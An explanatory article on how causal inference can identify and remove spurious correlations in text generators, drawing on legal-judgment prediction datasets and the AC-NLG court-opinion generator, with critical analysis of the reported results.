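# Removing spurious correlations from generated text with causal inference

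## How text generators learn misleading associations, and what causal inference adds

A text generator is a program that takes an input and writes text in response, such as a summary of a case file, a review with a requested tone, or a reply to a question. Current generators are mostly language models, which learn from very large collections of existing writing how likely each word is to follow the words before it. Some of the associations they learn are useful, such as the one between a positive tone and words of praise. But if the praise in a collection happens to come mostly from people writing about cafés, a generator learns to associate praise with words about coffee just as readily. Researchers call such an association a spurious correlation. Causal inference, the part of statistics that separates what causes an outcome from what merely accompanies it, provides terms for identifying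 these associations and some formulas for removing them.

### What a language model copies from its data

A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the input and the words already written:

P(text | input) = P(w₁ | input) × P(w₂ | input, w₁) × P(w₃ | input, w₁, w₂) × …

Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next in each passage from the collection. A model scores best when its probabilities equal the frequencies in the collection. If two thirds of the positive reviews mention coffee, a perfectly trained model given the instruction "positive" mentions coffee in two thirds of its reviews. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this as density estimation, in which the model approximates the probability distribution that its training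 texts came from.

This learning takes no account of why two things occur together. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) write in their survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that the usual architectures don't distinguish between causes, effects and confounders. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) even call the reliance on spurious associations "a feature, not a bug", because a model that ignored a useful cue would predict less accurately as long as new data resembled the training data.

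A pattern that recurs thousands of times is also much easier to learn than a single fact. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An experiment in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models guess such facts from recurring patterns. It used 20,000 invented people, each with a name and six attributes such as birth city and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. Surnames therefore carried no information at ρ = 0 and nearly always predicted the attribute at ρ = 0.9. Every training sentence was true of the person it described. As ρ rose, models confidently gave people the attribute associated with their surname, whether or not it was correct, and training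 them to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people became less effective. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, whose confidence was higher when the things named in the question and answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles. This evidence is weaker because appearing in the same article is only a proxy for a correlation in the training data. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for real training data because it used a model's full training corpus. It found that the base model's text reproduced the corpus's gender shares across 220 occupations, with slight exaggeration.

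### The causal vocabulary

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something in the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. This section uses a somewhat tighter definition, an association in the data that does not reflect the relation the task is about and may vanish when conditions change. In a medical example from Feder and colleagues, a research centre trains a program to recognise a disease from notes written at several hospitals. Suppose one hospital sees the disease often and also opens every note with the same boilerplate. The boilerplate then predicts the disease, and the program does worse at hospitals outside the collection. For this to happen, some factor, here the hospital, must carry information about both the wording and the diagnosis, and its link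 with the diagnosis must be one that need not hold elsewhere.

A *structural causal model* describes how the data were generated. It consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from its causes and random noise. In a small model of reviews, the kind of venue might influence how pleased the customer is, and the two together might determine the words.

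Three arrangements of arrows matter most, and Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) set them out in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*.

- A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate without either causing the other. If cafés please their customers more than bars do, and also sell more coffee, then praise and coffee turn up in the same reviews.
- A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. An enthusiastic reviewer may write at greater length, and readers may find the longer review more helpful, so length carries the effect of enthusiasm on helpfulness.
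- A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. If a film site keeps only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many while most romantic comedies do, then genre and quality correlate in the site's data even if they are unrelated among films at large.

The film case shows why colliders need separate treatment. Looking only at cases that share one value of a collider creates an association that was not there, whereas doing the same with a confounder or a mediator removes the association that runs through it.

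An *intervention*, written do(x), sets a variable to a value from outside the system. Selecting the positive reviews from an archive is observation, and it yields whatever venues those reviews cover. Commissioning a positive review of a randomly chosen venue is an intervention on sentiment. It deletes every arrow that points into sentiment in the diagram, because the venue no longer affects sentiment.

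A *counterfactual* concerns one particular case, such as what this review of this bar would have said if the same customer had been disappointed. The standard method is to infer everything else about the case (the venue, the writer's habits) from the actual text, change the sentiment, and then use the model's rules to generate the new text. An intervention, by contrast, describes what happens across a population.

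### Cafés and bars

Suppose a collection holds 50 café reviews and 50 bar reviews. Regardless of sentiment, 80% of the café reviews and 10% of the bar reviews mention coffee.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 40, of which 32 mention coffee | 10, of which 8 mention coffee |
| Bar | 10, of which 1 mentions coffee | 40, of which 4 mention coffee |
| Total | 50, of which 33 mention coffee | 50, of which 12 mention coffee |

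From the bottom row, P(coffee | positive) = 33/50 = 0.66 and P(coffee | negative) = 12/50 = 0.24. A generator that has learned these frequencies mentions coffee almost three times as often in positive text as in negative text. Yet within cafés, and within bars, sentiment makes no difference to how often coffee is mentioned.

The gap comes from the mixture. Writing a for the sentiment, x for the text (or here, the mention of coffee) and z for the venue, the ordinary conditional probability breaks up as

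P(x | a) = Σ_z P(x | a, z) · P(z | a)

and the second factor does the damage. Four fifths of the positive reviews are about cafés, so the positive figure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. Only a fifth of the negative ones are, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

*Backdoor adjustment* computes the effect of an intervention by averaging over the confounder's overall distribution. In the formula it replaces P(z | a) with P(z):

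P(x | do(a)) = Σ_z P(x | a, z) · P(z)

Half of all reviews, positive and negative together, are about cafés. The sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 for either sentiment, so setting the sentiment does not change the probability that a review mentions coffee. In *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, Hu and Li (2022) compare these two formulas for whole texts and propose that a generator following an instruction should sample from the second.

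The calculation works only if the venue was recorded, venue is the only confounder, and every combination of sentiment and venue occurs in the data. If there were no positive bar reviews, P(coffee | positive, bar) would be undefined and the sum could not be computed. The last condition is easy to check with two venues, but Feder and colleagues warn that it is unlikely to hold when the confounder is itself a text, because texts have so many features that nearly every text has a unique combination of them.

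The figure of 0.66 accurately describes the archive. Someone who wants typical positive reviews from this collection should get ones that mention coffee two times out of three. Veitch and colleagues say that the analyst has to judge whether a dependence counts as spurious for the use at hand.

### When the same formula gives the wrong answer

The same numbers could also apply to a different situation, in which the table's rows are topics. Fifty reviews are about the drinks and 50 are about the service, all from the same venue. Pleased customers mostly write about what they drank, and displeased ones mostly about how long they waited for it. Reviews about drinks mention coffee 80% of the time, and reviews about service mention it 10% of the time.

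The topic is now a mediator. Mood influences topic, and topic influences whether the review mentions coffee, so pleasing a customer does raise the chance of a mention from 0.24 to 0.66. Backdoor adjustment still returns 0.45 for both moods, which is now wrong because averaging over topics blocks the only path from mood to coffee. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias. A generator built on this estimate would write half of its happy reviews about the service, which happy customers in this example do not do.

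Adjusting for a common effect of input and output can instead create a difference where none exists. For example, a site might have 100 reviews, 25 for each combination of sentiment (positive or negative) and coffee (mentioned or not), so that coffee appears in half the positive reviews and half the negative ones. The site's editors feature four in five of the reviews that are positive, mention coffee, or both, and one in five of the rest. If z is whether a review is featured, the formula gives 0.50 for positive reviews and 0.59 for negative ones (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2).

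A medical puzzle of this type lasted for years. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies of low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do malnutrition and birth defects. As Cinelli and colleagues explain, the low weight of a baby whose mother did not smoke is therefore more likely to come from one of the other, deadlier causes.

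Even a very large collection of reviews could not show which story is true. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) considers a treatment, a recovery and a third variable. If the third variable is the patient's gender, one should analyze men and women separately; if it is blood pressure after the treatment, one should analyze all patients together. The causal diagrams for these two cases can generate exactly the same data, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that a drug does not change a patient's gender. That knowledge is easy to come by for reviews. For a judgment or a nurse's biography, people may reasonably disagree about the causal diagram, and Kaddour and colleagues concede that many such assumptions cannot be tested with the available data.

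### Why generation is harder than classification

Much of the causal work on language concerns classifiers, programs that read a text and return one label from a short list. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some irrelevant feature were set to z. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier f counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted sentiment.

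A generator cannot and should not meet that requirement. The same change in a request for a restaurant review should affect which dishes the review mentions but not how warm it is. Someone has to decide which parts of the text may depend on the changed word.

Causal formulas are also harder to apply when the outcome is text. A review shows its sentiment in almost every line, whereas the yes-or-no outcome of a drug study reveals little about which drug the patient took. Hu and Li point out that a model that infers hidden confounders from the text can therefore pick up the sentiment too, and then ignore the instruction meant to control it.

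An association can also appear in many different features of a text. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 write 19,200 short stories about workers. They measured vocabulary, variety of content, sentiment, and regard, meaning how favourably a text presents a person's social standing. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the later training stages increased variety of content more in stories about men than in stories about women, a difference that counting pronouns would not detect. The increase for men was 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women it was 0.27 after the first of these stages and not significant after the other two.

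The trigger can be just as indirect. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine models sentences in which an unnamed person only walks past something stereotypically gendered, such as a cosmetics store, and asked for the person's likely gender. Female-associated concepts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, including male-associated ones, walking past had 73% of the effect of shopping there. Eight of the nine were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the strongest current systems is unclear.

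A classifier's mistakes can be counted against known labels, but there is no list of correct positive reviews of a bar against which to check a generated one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for errors in general, a generator's error rate is at least roughly twice the error rate of a classifier, built from that same generator, that sorts valid texts from invalid ones. Their theorem assumes that each text is either valid or not, which is often disputed for bias, since a single story about a female nurse is unobjectionable but a thousand of them may not be. Measuring bias therefore requires comparing whole sets of outputs, and according to *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022), different experimental settings can drastically shift the conclusion. In *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) single out decoding, the procedure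 that picks actual words from the model's probabilities, as a little-studied source of bias. Decoding does not always matter much. Thaler and colleagues tried four decoding settings and several types of prompt, which together explained under 3% of the variation in gender shares.

### Three meanings of "bias"

*Class imbalance* means that one outcome is more common than the others. If 90% of reviews are positive, for both cafés and bars, a generator given no instructions writes mostly positive reviews. Court records in which the lender nearly always wins are also imbalanced. Imbalance can arise without a third variable, and a more balanced dataset may be enough to correct it.

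*Confounding* is the problem in the café example, and equal category counts do not remove it. The collection had 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and 50 cafés and 50 bars, but still contained the false link between praise and coffee.

A *social stereotype* links a group of people to a trait or role that a text should not assume of an individual member. The link can be statistically accurate. Most nurses are women, so a generator that writes its nurses as women may be reflecting the workforce correctly, with no confounder for the backdoor formula to average over. The objection is that the text assumes an individual nurse is a woman because most nurses are.

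Changing the overall gender balance of generated text can leave occupational stereotypes in place. In the stories that Gadhia and colleagues collected without a stated gender, the odds of a female worker rose to 2.31, then 2.77, then 3.14 times those of the base model over successive stages of later training. The differences between occupations persisted, and women were now over-represented relative to US labour statistics in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Labour statistics are only one possible standard. Chen and colleagues hold that an unbiased model, given no informative evidence of a person's gender, should either name no gender or treat all genders as equally likely. A model that made nurses female as often as they are in the workforce would match the labour statistics but fail this second standard.

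## Finding misleading cues in legal records

The confounder in the café example was easy to identify, but in court records someone has to find the misleading variables first and then argue that the law gives them no weight. Most work on this problem concerns legal judgment prediction, in which a program reads the facts of a case and predicts the outcome. These programs are classifiers and do not write text, but they learn from the same records as legal text generators.

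### A dataset in which one word predicted the outcome

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, worked with two existing datasets of about 11,000 cases each. Their classifier read the "Facts" section of a judgment. In the simplest of four tasks, it predicted whether the court had found any violation at all. The training cases for that task had some odd features:

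| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases among them | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Share containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |

Much of this comes from labelling inadmissible cases as "no violation", even though the court never examined whether a violation took place. A complaint is inadmissible if, for example, the applicant filed too late or had not yet tried the domestic courts. The facts in these cases almost always open with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, that information is in a separate "Procedure" section, which the dataset omits. That section comes first in the judgment, so the paragraph numbers in the facts of admissible cases start higher.

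A classifier could therefore sort most of the cases by where the numbering began, and this one apparently did. It scored 81.2 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that gives each class equal weight. When Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the score fell to 51.2, about the level of random guessing. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a violation case also flipped the predictions of trained models. But a new classifier trained without paragraph numbers scored 82.7. Accuracy on the original test set did not reveal the problem, and removing one cue did not force the classifier to use the legally relevant facts.

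### Choosing the cues and hiding them

To find less visible cues, Santosh and colleagues trained decision trees, simple classifiers that here applied at most three successive tests to the words in a text. They noted which words the trees used, removed those words, trained new trees and repeated the process. A statistical filter discarded words that were too rare to matter. Oana Ichim, a co-author and expert on the court, then sorted the remaining words into legally relevant and spurious ones, which took far less work than annotating thousands of cases.

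Ichim counted a word as relevant only if it could enter legal reasoning on its own. For the simplest task, she marked "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph" as spurious. Some of her choices for the other tasks are more debatable. She rejected "religious" because restrictions on religion can fall under several articles, and the court decides such cases on criteria such as tolerance and pluralism. She also rejected "arrested" and "detained", although an arrest surely gives some indication of which rights are at stake. The paper acknowledges that different experts might classify the words differently.

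Two more cues were the length of the facts and the identity of the state. A judge should not rule against a state because of which state it is. But the paper mentions that some fact patterns, such as prison overcrowding, are specific to particular states. In those cases the state influences the facts, which properly influence the outcome, so the facts are a mediator. Hiding everything that reveals the state may also hide the overcrowding.

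The hiding itself uses *adversarial training*. A feature extractor F turns the text x into a list of numbers, from which a classifier C predicts the outcome y. For each unwanted attribute k, a further classifier D_k, called a discriminator, tries to predict the attribute's value y_k from the same numbers. The discriminators learn to make as few errors as possible, while F and C learn to minimise

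L(C(F(x)), y) − Σ_k λ_k · L(D_k(F(x)), y_k)

where L measures prediction error and λ_k sets how strongly to hide attribute k. Because of the minus sign, F improves its score when the discriminators fail. If training succeeds, the numbers still help to predict the outcome but no longer reveal the state, the length or the marked words.

The procedure suppresses an attribute regardless of why it correlates with the outcome, so it is not backdoor adjustment. Santosh and colleagues say they use "deconfounding" broadly, to cover reverse causation and other spurious correlations.

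They then compared the paragraphs that most influenced each prediction with those an expert had marked as relevant. If the expert marked five paragraphs, the measure is the percentage of the classifier's top five that the expert also marked.

| Task | Agreement, random choice | Agreement, original classifier | Agreement, all cues hidden | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, all cues hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
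| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Articles the applicant invoked | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Articles the court found violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Articles violated, given those invoked | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 68.2 | 69.3 |

On the simplest task, the original classifier agreed with the expert barely more often than a random choice of paragraphs would. Hiding the cues raised agreement in every task and changed accuracy little. But the gains in agreement were small, and each agreement score has a standard error of about three points because the annotated samples contained at most 50 cases. On three of the four test sets, the full method did significantly better than a classifier that lacked only the paragraph numbers. Still, more than half of its top paragraphs were ones the expert had not marked.

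Ichim also rated the words that the models focused on in 40 cases, with the order varied so that it would not reveal the model. On a scale from −2 to 2, her rating of whether the highlighted words were sufficient rose from 0.15 to 0.55. But she had chosen the words to hide and annotated the paragraphs for the simplest task. The gains on the other three tasks are better evidence, because those annotations came from an earlier project.

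### Causal graphs for similar charges

In *Everything Has a Cause*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021) tried to build the causal diagram automatically, with little expert help. Their task was to distinguish similar charges in Chinese criminal cases. For example, embezzlement and misappropriation of public funds both involve using a position of authority to obtain money, but the embezzler keeps it, while the other offender uses it temporarily, perhaps for profit. They used five sets of similar charges, with 3,888 to 10,648 cases per set.

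The program extracts keywords for each charge and groups similar ones into factors, such as "lie" or "money", which are either present or absent in a case. A causal discovery algorithm then proposes arrows between factors and charges from the statistical dependencies among them. The data often leave an arrow's direction open or cannot rule out a hidden common cause. The program therefore samples many graphs, settling each doubtful arrow at random, and gives more weight to graphs that fit the data well. For an arrow from factor T to charge Y, it estimates the strength

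ψ = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

A factor's strength is how much more often the charge would apply if the factor were present than if it were absent. The program estimates this by comparing cases with a similar probability of containing the factor, given the observed confounders. For a new case, the program adds up the strengths of the factors it finds and passes the totals to an ordinary classifier.

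With 1% of the data for training, this method averaged 69.3% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for the best ordinary neural network. With 50%, the averages were 84.5% and 83.4%. A neural network trained to attend to words with high causal strength did best, at 85.4%. In robbery and kidnapping cases, this network attended to words like "grab" and "rob", while the ordinary network attended to words like "bag" and "value".

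It is less clear how much of the improvement came from causality. A version that linked factors whenever their correlation exceeded 0.5 reached 68.2% with little data, almost as good as the causal graph, though it fell seven points behind with more data. Liu and colleagues also deliberately left out pre-trained language models, so we can infer little about current systems from their results. They tested a graph's robustness by replacing a factor with random values and confirming that its estimated effect fell to about zero, but a spurious correlation would also disappear in this test.

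The program is known to struggle with negation and pronouns, and may count something the victim did as an act of the defendant. Grouping keywords also loses legally important distinctions. The factor "kill" covers both beating and shooting, though a fatal beating is more likely than a fatal shooting to be involuntary manslaughter. *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) addresses uncertain arrows in the causal graph by adding a language model's prior knowledge to the statistical search. This reduces the guesswork, but the language model may have learned some of the associations that the graph is supposed to expose.

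### Full stops as evidence

Other researchers look at how often words occur. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divide a case description into causal information, which should decide the judgment, and non-causal information, which should not. If a description says that a 47-year-old man robbed Alice of her car, the robbery is causal, while his age, his sex and words like "a" and "of" are non-causal.

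Researchers examined Legal-BERT, a language model trained on legal text, by masking each word in turn and recording how far the score of the correct answer fell. The 5% of words with the largest effect were enough to preserve 92% of the model's performance on human rights cases (an F1 of 66.7 instead of 72.4). The most frequent of these were words and punctuation marks such as "the", "of", the comma and the full stop. In one case, masking a single square bracket switched the prediction between no violation and violations of six articles.

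These findings are weaker than they look. The procedure selects words by their effect on the correct answer's score, so the selection reveals something about the answer. Function words are also the most common words in English and would dominate even a random 5%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that the frequencies of the influential words follow the same distribution as those in the training data, which is what a random selection would produce. Showing that the model relies disproportionately on full stops would require comparing how often a full stop is influential with how often it occurs.

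Their main remedy changes the model's attention scores, which govern how much each word's representation draws on the other words. A grammatical tool extracts relations such as "she – was entitled to – special allowances". If S is the matrix of attention scores and A marks the word pairs that appear in these relations, the new scores are

S′ = αS + (1 − α)(S ⊙ A)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Marked pairs keep their scores, and all others are multiplied by α, a number between 0 and 1. On predicting which articles the court found violated, this raised macro-F1 from 66.0 to 68.5. A second method, which blends the extracted relations into the input, reached 67.4. But the tool identifies grammatical relations, and "Bob is 47" is as good a relation as "Bob robbed Alice". It has no knowledge of which one matters in law.

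The robustness tests used eight kinds of small edit, such as masking an article or removing a paragraph number. The 2022 paper states that such edits changed at least 14.4% of Legal-BERT's judgments, but in its results for the violation task the figure is below 0.4% for every kind of edit, which left little to repair. These results probably differ from the 30-point fall that Santosh and colleagues observed because the edits here were small and this version of the dataset contains only admissible cases, so the numbering revealed much less. Testing with generic edits does not replace knowing how a dataset was built.

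### Facts written after the decision

The text describing the events of a case often does not exist in final form before the decision, although all of these methods treat it as if it did. At the European Court of Human Rights, staff draft the facts during the proceedings and finalise them only once the outcome is settled. The court may stress the failures of national authorities when it finds a violation, and their efforts when it does not.

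Liu and colleagues forbid any arrow from a charge to a fact, on the grounds that judges decide from the facts. But their example of a fraud case describes the defendant as "defrauding" the victim of 19,000 yuan, and "defraud" is one of the factors in their causal graph for fraud. A court that has already decided on fraud would naturally choose that word. The decision would then have influenced the description, and the algorithm cannot represent that possibility.

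*Causal Inference with Legal Texts* (Soh, 2021) explains why this is so damaging. Suppose a researcher tests whether pleading guilty shortens a sentence by comparing cases whose judgments are alike except for the plea. Soh calls judgments "post-treatment and post-outcome variables" because judges write them after they know the plea and have chosen the sentence, and write them to justify that choice. Holding the judgment constant while varying the plea is contradictory, because both the plea and the sentence helped to shape the text. The judgment is a collider, and adjusting for it is misleading, as it was with the featured reviews in the previous section.

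Soh recommends using earlier documents, such as the briefs of both parties or the judgment of a lower court. Neither is neutral, and using them does not remove the other difficulties. He used 7,046 petitions to the US Supreme Court to study whether a case's court of origin affects its chance of a hearing. His estimates varied with how he converted the briefs into numbers, how he matched them and which statistical technique he used.

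Patent applications also predate the decision, but not everything that predicts it is in their text. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), simple models predicted from an application's text whether the patent office would grant it, with an AUC of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rate at which the same examiner granted other applications reached 0.68 without using the text, so an expert reading lists of predictive words would never find this variable.

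Where only finished judgments are available, researchers can at least estimate how much the wording reveals. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, did this for 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, using short summaries of the facts. A language model flagged 200 of 5,000 three-word phrases as hints about the outcome, among them "claimant failed to". The macro-F1 scores were:

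- 62.3 for a classifier using all 5,000 phrases
- 60.9 for the same classifier with the 200 phrases removed from the test cases
- 61.6 for a classifier retrained without them
- 56.1 for a classifier using only the 200 phrases
- about 51 for legal experts who read the same summaries

The hints alone were enough to beat the experts, but removing them barely reduced performance. Watson and colleagues conclude that useful legal information remains in the text, although many hints may remain too. Two legal reviewers checked 30 of the phrases, and the language model agreed with one of them on 67% and with the other on only 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which a claimant would know before the hearing.

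A cleaner test uses documents from before the judgment. Watson and colleagues report that Medvedeva and colleagues did this for the European Court of Human Rights in 2021 and found that performance dropped. Some of that drop may have occurred because early documents do not contain everything the court eventually considers.

### From predicting outcomes to writing text

None of these experiments generated text, but the same problem with the data affects generators. A program that learns to write the court's view, the subject of the next section, trains on facts that may already have been worded to fit that view. It would not have those hints if it were given only a claimant's account before trial. The search for cues also works for generators, because it examines the records and not the model. If a tree with three questions can predict the outcome from the word "represented", a generator can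 learn the same association.

Hiding the cues is harder to transfer to text generation, because a written judgment normally has to name the respondent state and the applicant's lawyer, which a classifier never needs to mention. Erasing them from the generator's internal representation would produce worse judgments. The generator has to be able to name the state without the state affecting who wins, but the adversarial formula above doesn't distinguish between these parts of the output.

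One can still test for the dependence by changing the cue in the input and checking whether the decision in the generated text changes, much as the JudiFair audit, covered later, does for sentencing. Reading the reasons in a generated judgment can't replace this test, because a program could base its decision on the paragraph numbers and still justify it by the right to a fair trial.

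## Generating court opinions from one-sided records

Researchers use the term "court's view" for the passage of a Chinese judgment that gives the court's reasons and its decision on the claims or charges. Several groups have built programs that write this passage from the facts of a case. *De-Biased Court's View Generation with Causality* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2020) applied backdoor adjustment to the task. Its program, AC-NLG, drafts opinions on private loans for Chinese trial judges, who may close around 250 cases a year. It did much better than earlier programs in cases where the lender did not win everything. The improvement looks real, but the paper's causal formula can't explain it, because the program does not follow the formula.

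### The lending records

Wu and colleagues collected 66,904 judgments about private lending, the most common type of civil case in China. They divided each judgment into the plaintiff's claims, the facts and the court's view. Legal experts labelled a case "supported" only if the court accepted every claim, which gave 51,087 supported cases (76%) and 15,817 unsupported ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to plaintiffs suing when they expect to win. They announce a public dataset in the paper, but readers of the repository *Codes and data for De-biased Court's View Generation with Causality* can get the data only by email, pending approval.

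A "non-supported" case is often a partial win for the plaintiff. In one example, a lender asks for the return of $29,500 plus interest. The court orders the borrower to repay the loan but refuses the interest for lack of evidence, so the case counts as non-supported. Every non-supported example printed in the paper is a partial win like this. A generator therefore has to learn when to insert a sentence refusing one claim into an opinion that otherwise favours the lender.

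Programs trained on these records in the ordinary way tend to leave that sentence out. In another case, a lender asked the court to make defendants B and C jointly repay $495,000. The court ruled against B but rejected the claim against C for insufficient evidence. Wu and colleagues gave the case to a pointer-generator network (PGN), a standard text generator of the time that can copy words from its input. The opinion it generated called the plaintiff's claim "reasonable and legal" and did not mention C.

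### The causal argument

Wu and colleagues explain this failure with a causal diagram. In it, an unobserved mechanism, the plaintiffs' decision to sue, makes the collection of judgments D(J) imbalanced. D(J) then affects the program's internal representations of both the input I (the claims and facts) and the court's view V. D(J) is therefore a confounder, because it is a common cause of input and output.

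Let j be 1 if a case is supported and 0 if it is not. An ordinary generator learns

P(V | I) = Σ_j P(V | I, j) · P(j | I)

Wu and colleagues argue that if supported cases dominate the data, P(j = 1 | I) comes close to 1, and the generator writes a supportive opinion whatever the case. Backdoor adjustment replaces P(j | I) with P(j), each outcome's share of all cases, here 76% and 24%:

P(V | do(I)) = 0.76 · P(V | I, j = 1) + 0.24 · P(V | I, j = 0)

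The first step of this argument has a gap. A 76% majority means that P(j = 1) is 0.76, but P(j = 1 | I) can still be low for some cases. A generator that had learned the frequencies perfectly would assign a low probability of support to a lender's claim with no evidence of agreed interest. Real generators fall short of this because they are trained on fewer refusals and usually search for a single highly probable text when they write. If a case has a 60% chance of full support, such a search will tend to produce a supportive opinion every time.

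### One encoder, two decoders and a predictor

AC-NLG first reads the claims and the facts with a recurrent network that goes through each text in both directions and turns every word into a list of numbers. Chinese civil courts rule only on what the plaintiff asks for, so the program then marks the facts that bear on the claims. For each word i in the facts, it computes a weight q_ik for every word k in the claims and adds the weighted claim words to the fact word:

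h*_i = h_i + Σ_k q_ik · c_k

Here h_i stands for the fact word and c_k for the claim word. If the plaintiff asks for interest, a passage about interest in the facts can then stand out. A second recurrent network processes the result. Wu and colleagues call the whole component a claim-aware encoder.

Two decoders with the same structure then each write an opinion, copying names and sums from the input where necessary. One decoder learns only from supported cases and the other only from non-supported ones. During training, the program measures how poorly each decoder predicts the next word of the real opinion, but sets this loss to zero for the decoder that does not match the case's outcome. With 80% of the data used for training, the first decoder learns from about 40,900 opinions, the second from about 12,700, and the encoder from all of them.

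The last component is a predictor, which reads the encoder's output and estimates the probability that the court accepted every claim. Above 0.5, AC-NLG outputs the supportive opinion; otherwise it outputs the other one. All the parts train together on the loss

L = L_supported + L_non-supported + 0.1 · L_predictor

Wu and colleagues call the decoders "counterfactual" because only one of the two opinions can be correct. This use of the word is looser than is usual in causal inference, because the program never computes what the court would have written had one fact of the case been different.

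### What improved

Five annotators with legal backgrounds rated opinions for 500 test cases on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the cases were supported, and the annotators could compare each opinion with the real one.

| | PGN | AC-NLG |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment, supported cases | 3.34 | 3.52 |
| Judgment, non-supported cases | 1.78 | 3.24 |
| Reasons | 3.11 | 3.25 |
| Fluency | 3.41 | 3.50 |

The gap between supported and non-supported cases shrank from 1.56 points to 0.28. This is the best evidence for AC-NLG, since the annotators judged the decision in the text itself. Automatic scores for word overlap with the real opinion rose only slightly, from 48.8 to 50.8 for ROUGE-L and from 50.0 to 51.0 for average BLEU. This is unsurprising, because refusing a claim may change only a sentence or two in an opinion of almost 200 words.

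The paper's most prominent number measures the predictor's performance. Precision is the share of cases labelled non-supported that were correctly labelled, recall is the share of non-supported cases the predictor found, and F1 combines the two.

| Version of the predictor | Precision, non-supported | Recall, non-supported | F1, non-supported | F1, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without decoders | 56.9 | 44.3 | 49.8 | 76.3 |
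| Without claim-aware attention | 85.6 | 66.0 | 74.5 | 94.5 |
| Full model with oversampling | 62.8 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 90.0 |
| Full model | 81.5 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 94.6 |

Wu and colleagues credit the two decoders with raising F1 on non-supported cases from 49.8 to 76.9, but the lower figure comes from a weak baseline. On an archive with 76% supported cases, a predictor with the baseline's recall would be right about 72% of the time, while always answering "supported" would be right 76% of the time.

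The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The precision and recall in the first row are possible only if about 64% of the test cases were supported, whereas the other rows imply about 80%, and the paper gives 76% for every set. If the baseline had been tested on the same mix as the others, its F1 would probably have been even lower, at around 40. The discrepancy therefore does not exaggerate AC-NLG's gain, but it does make the size of that gain uncertain.

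It is also unclear whether the gain comes from having two decoders. The baseline has no decoder, so its encoder learns only from one yes-or-no label per case. Adding even one shared decoder would let the encoder also learn from the full text of the opinion, including the court's reasons. Wu and colleagues tested a version with one decoder, but they also removed its predictor, so it has no F1 score to compare. Testing a predictor with one shared decoder would have shown whether the second decoder helps.

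Oversampling is the usual simple remedy for imbalance. Wu and colleagues repeated non-supported cases until they were as numerous as supported ones, and conclude that this did not help. In AC-NLG it lowered recall on non-supported cases from 72.9 to 38.6, which is odd, because repeating one class normally makes a program predict it more often. The network may have memorised the repeated cases. Results with PGN were mixed: ROUGE-L fell from 48.8 to 48.0, but BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, rose from 92.6 to 94.8, most of the way to AC-NLG's 95.5.

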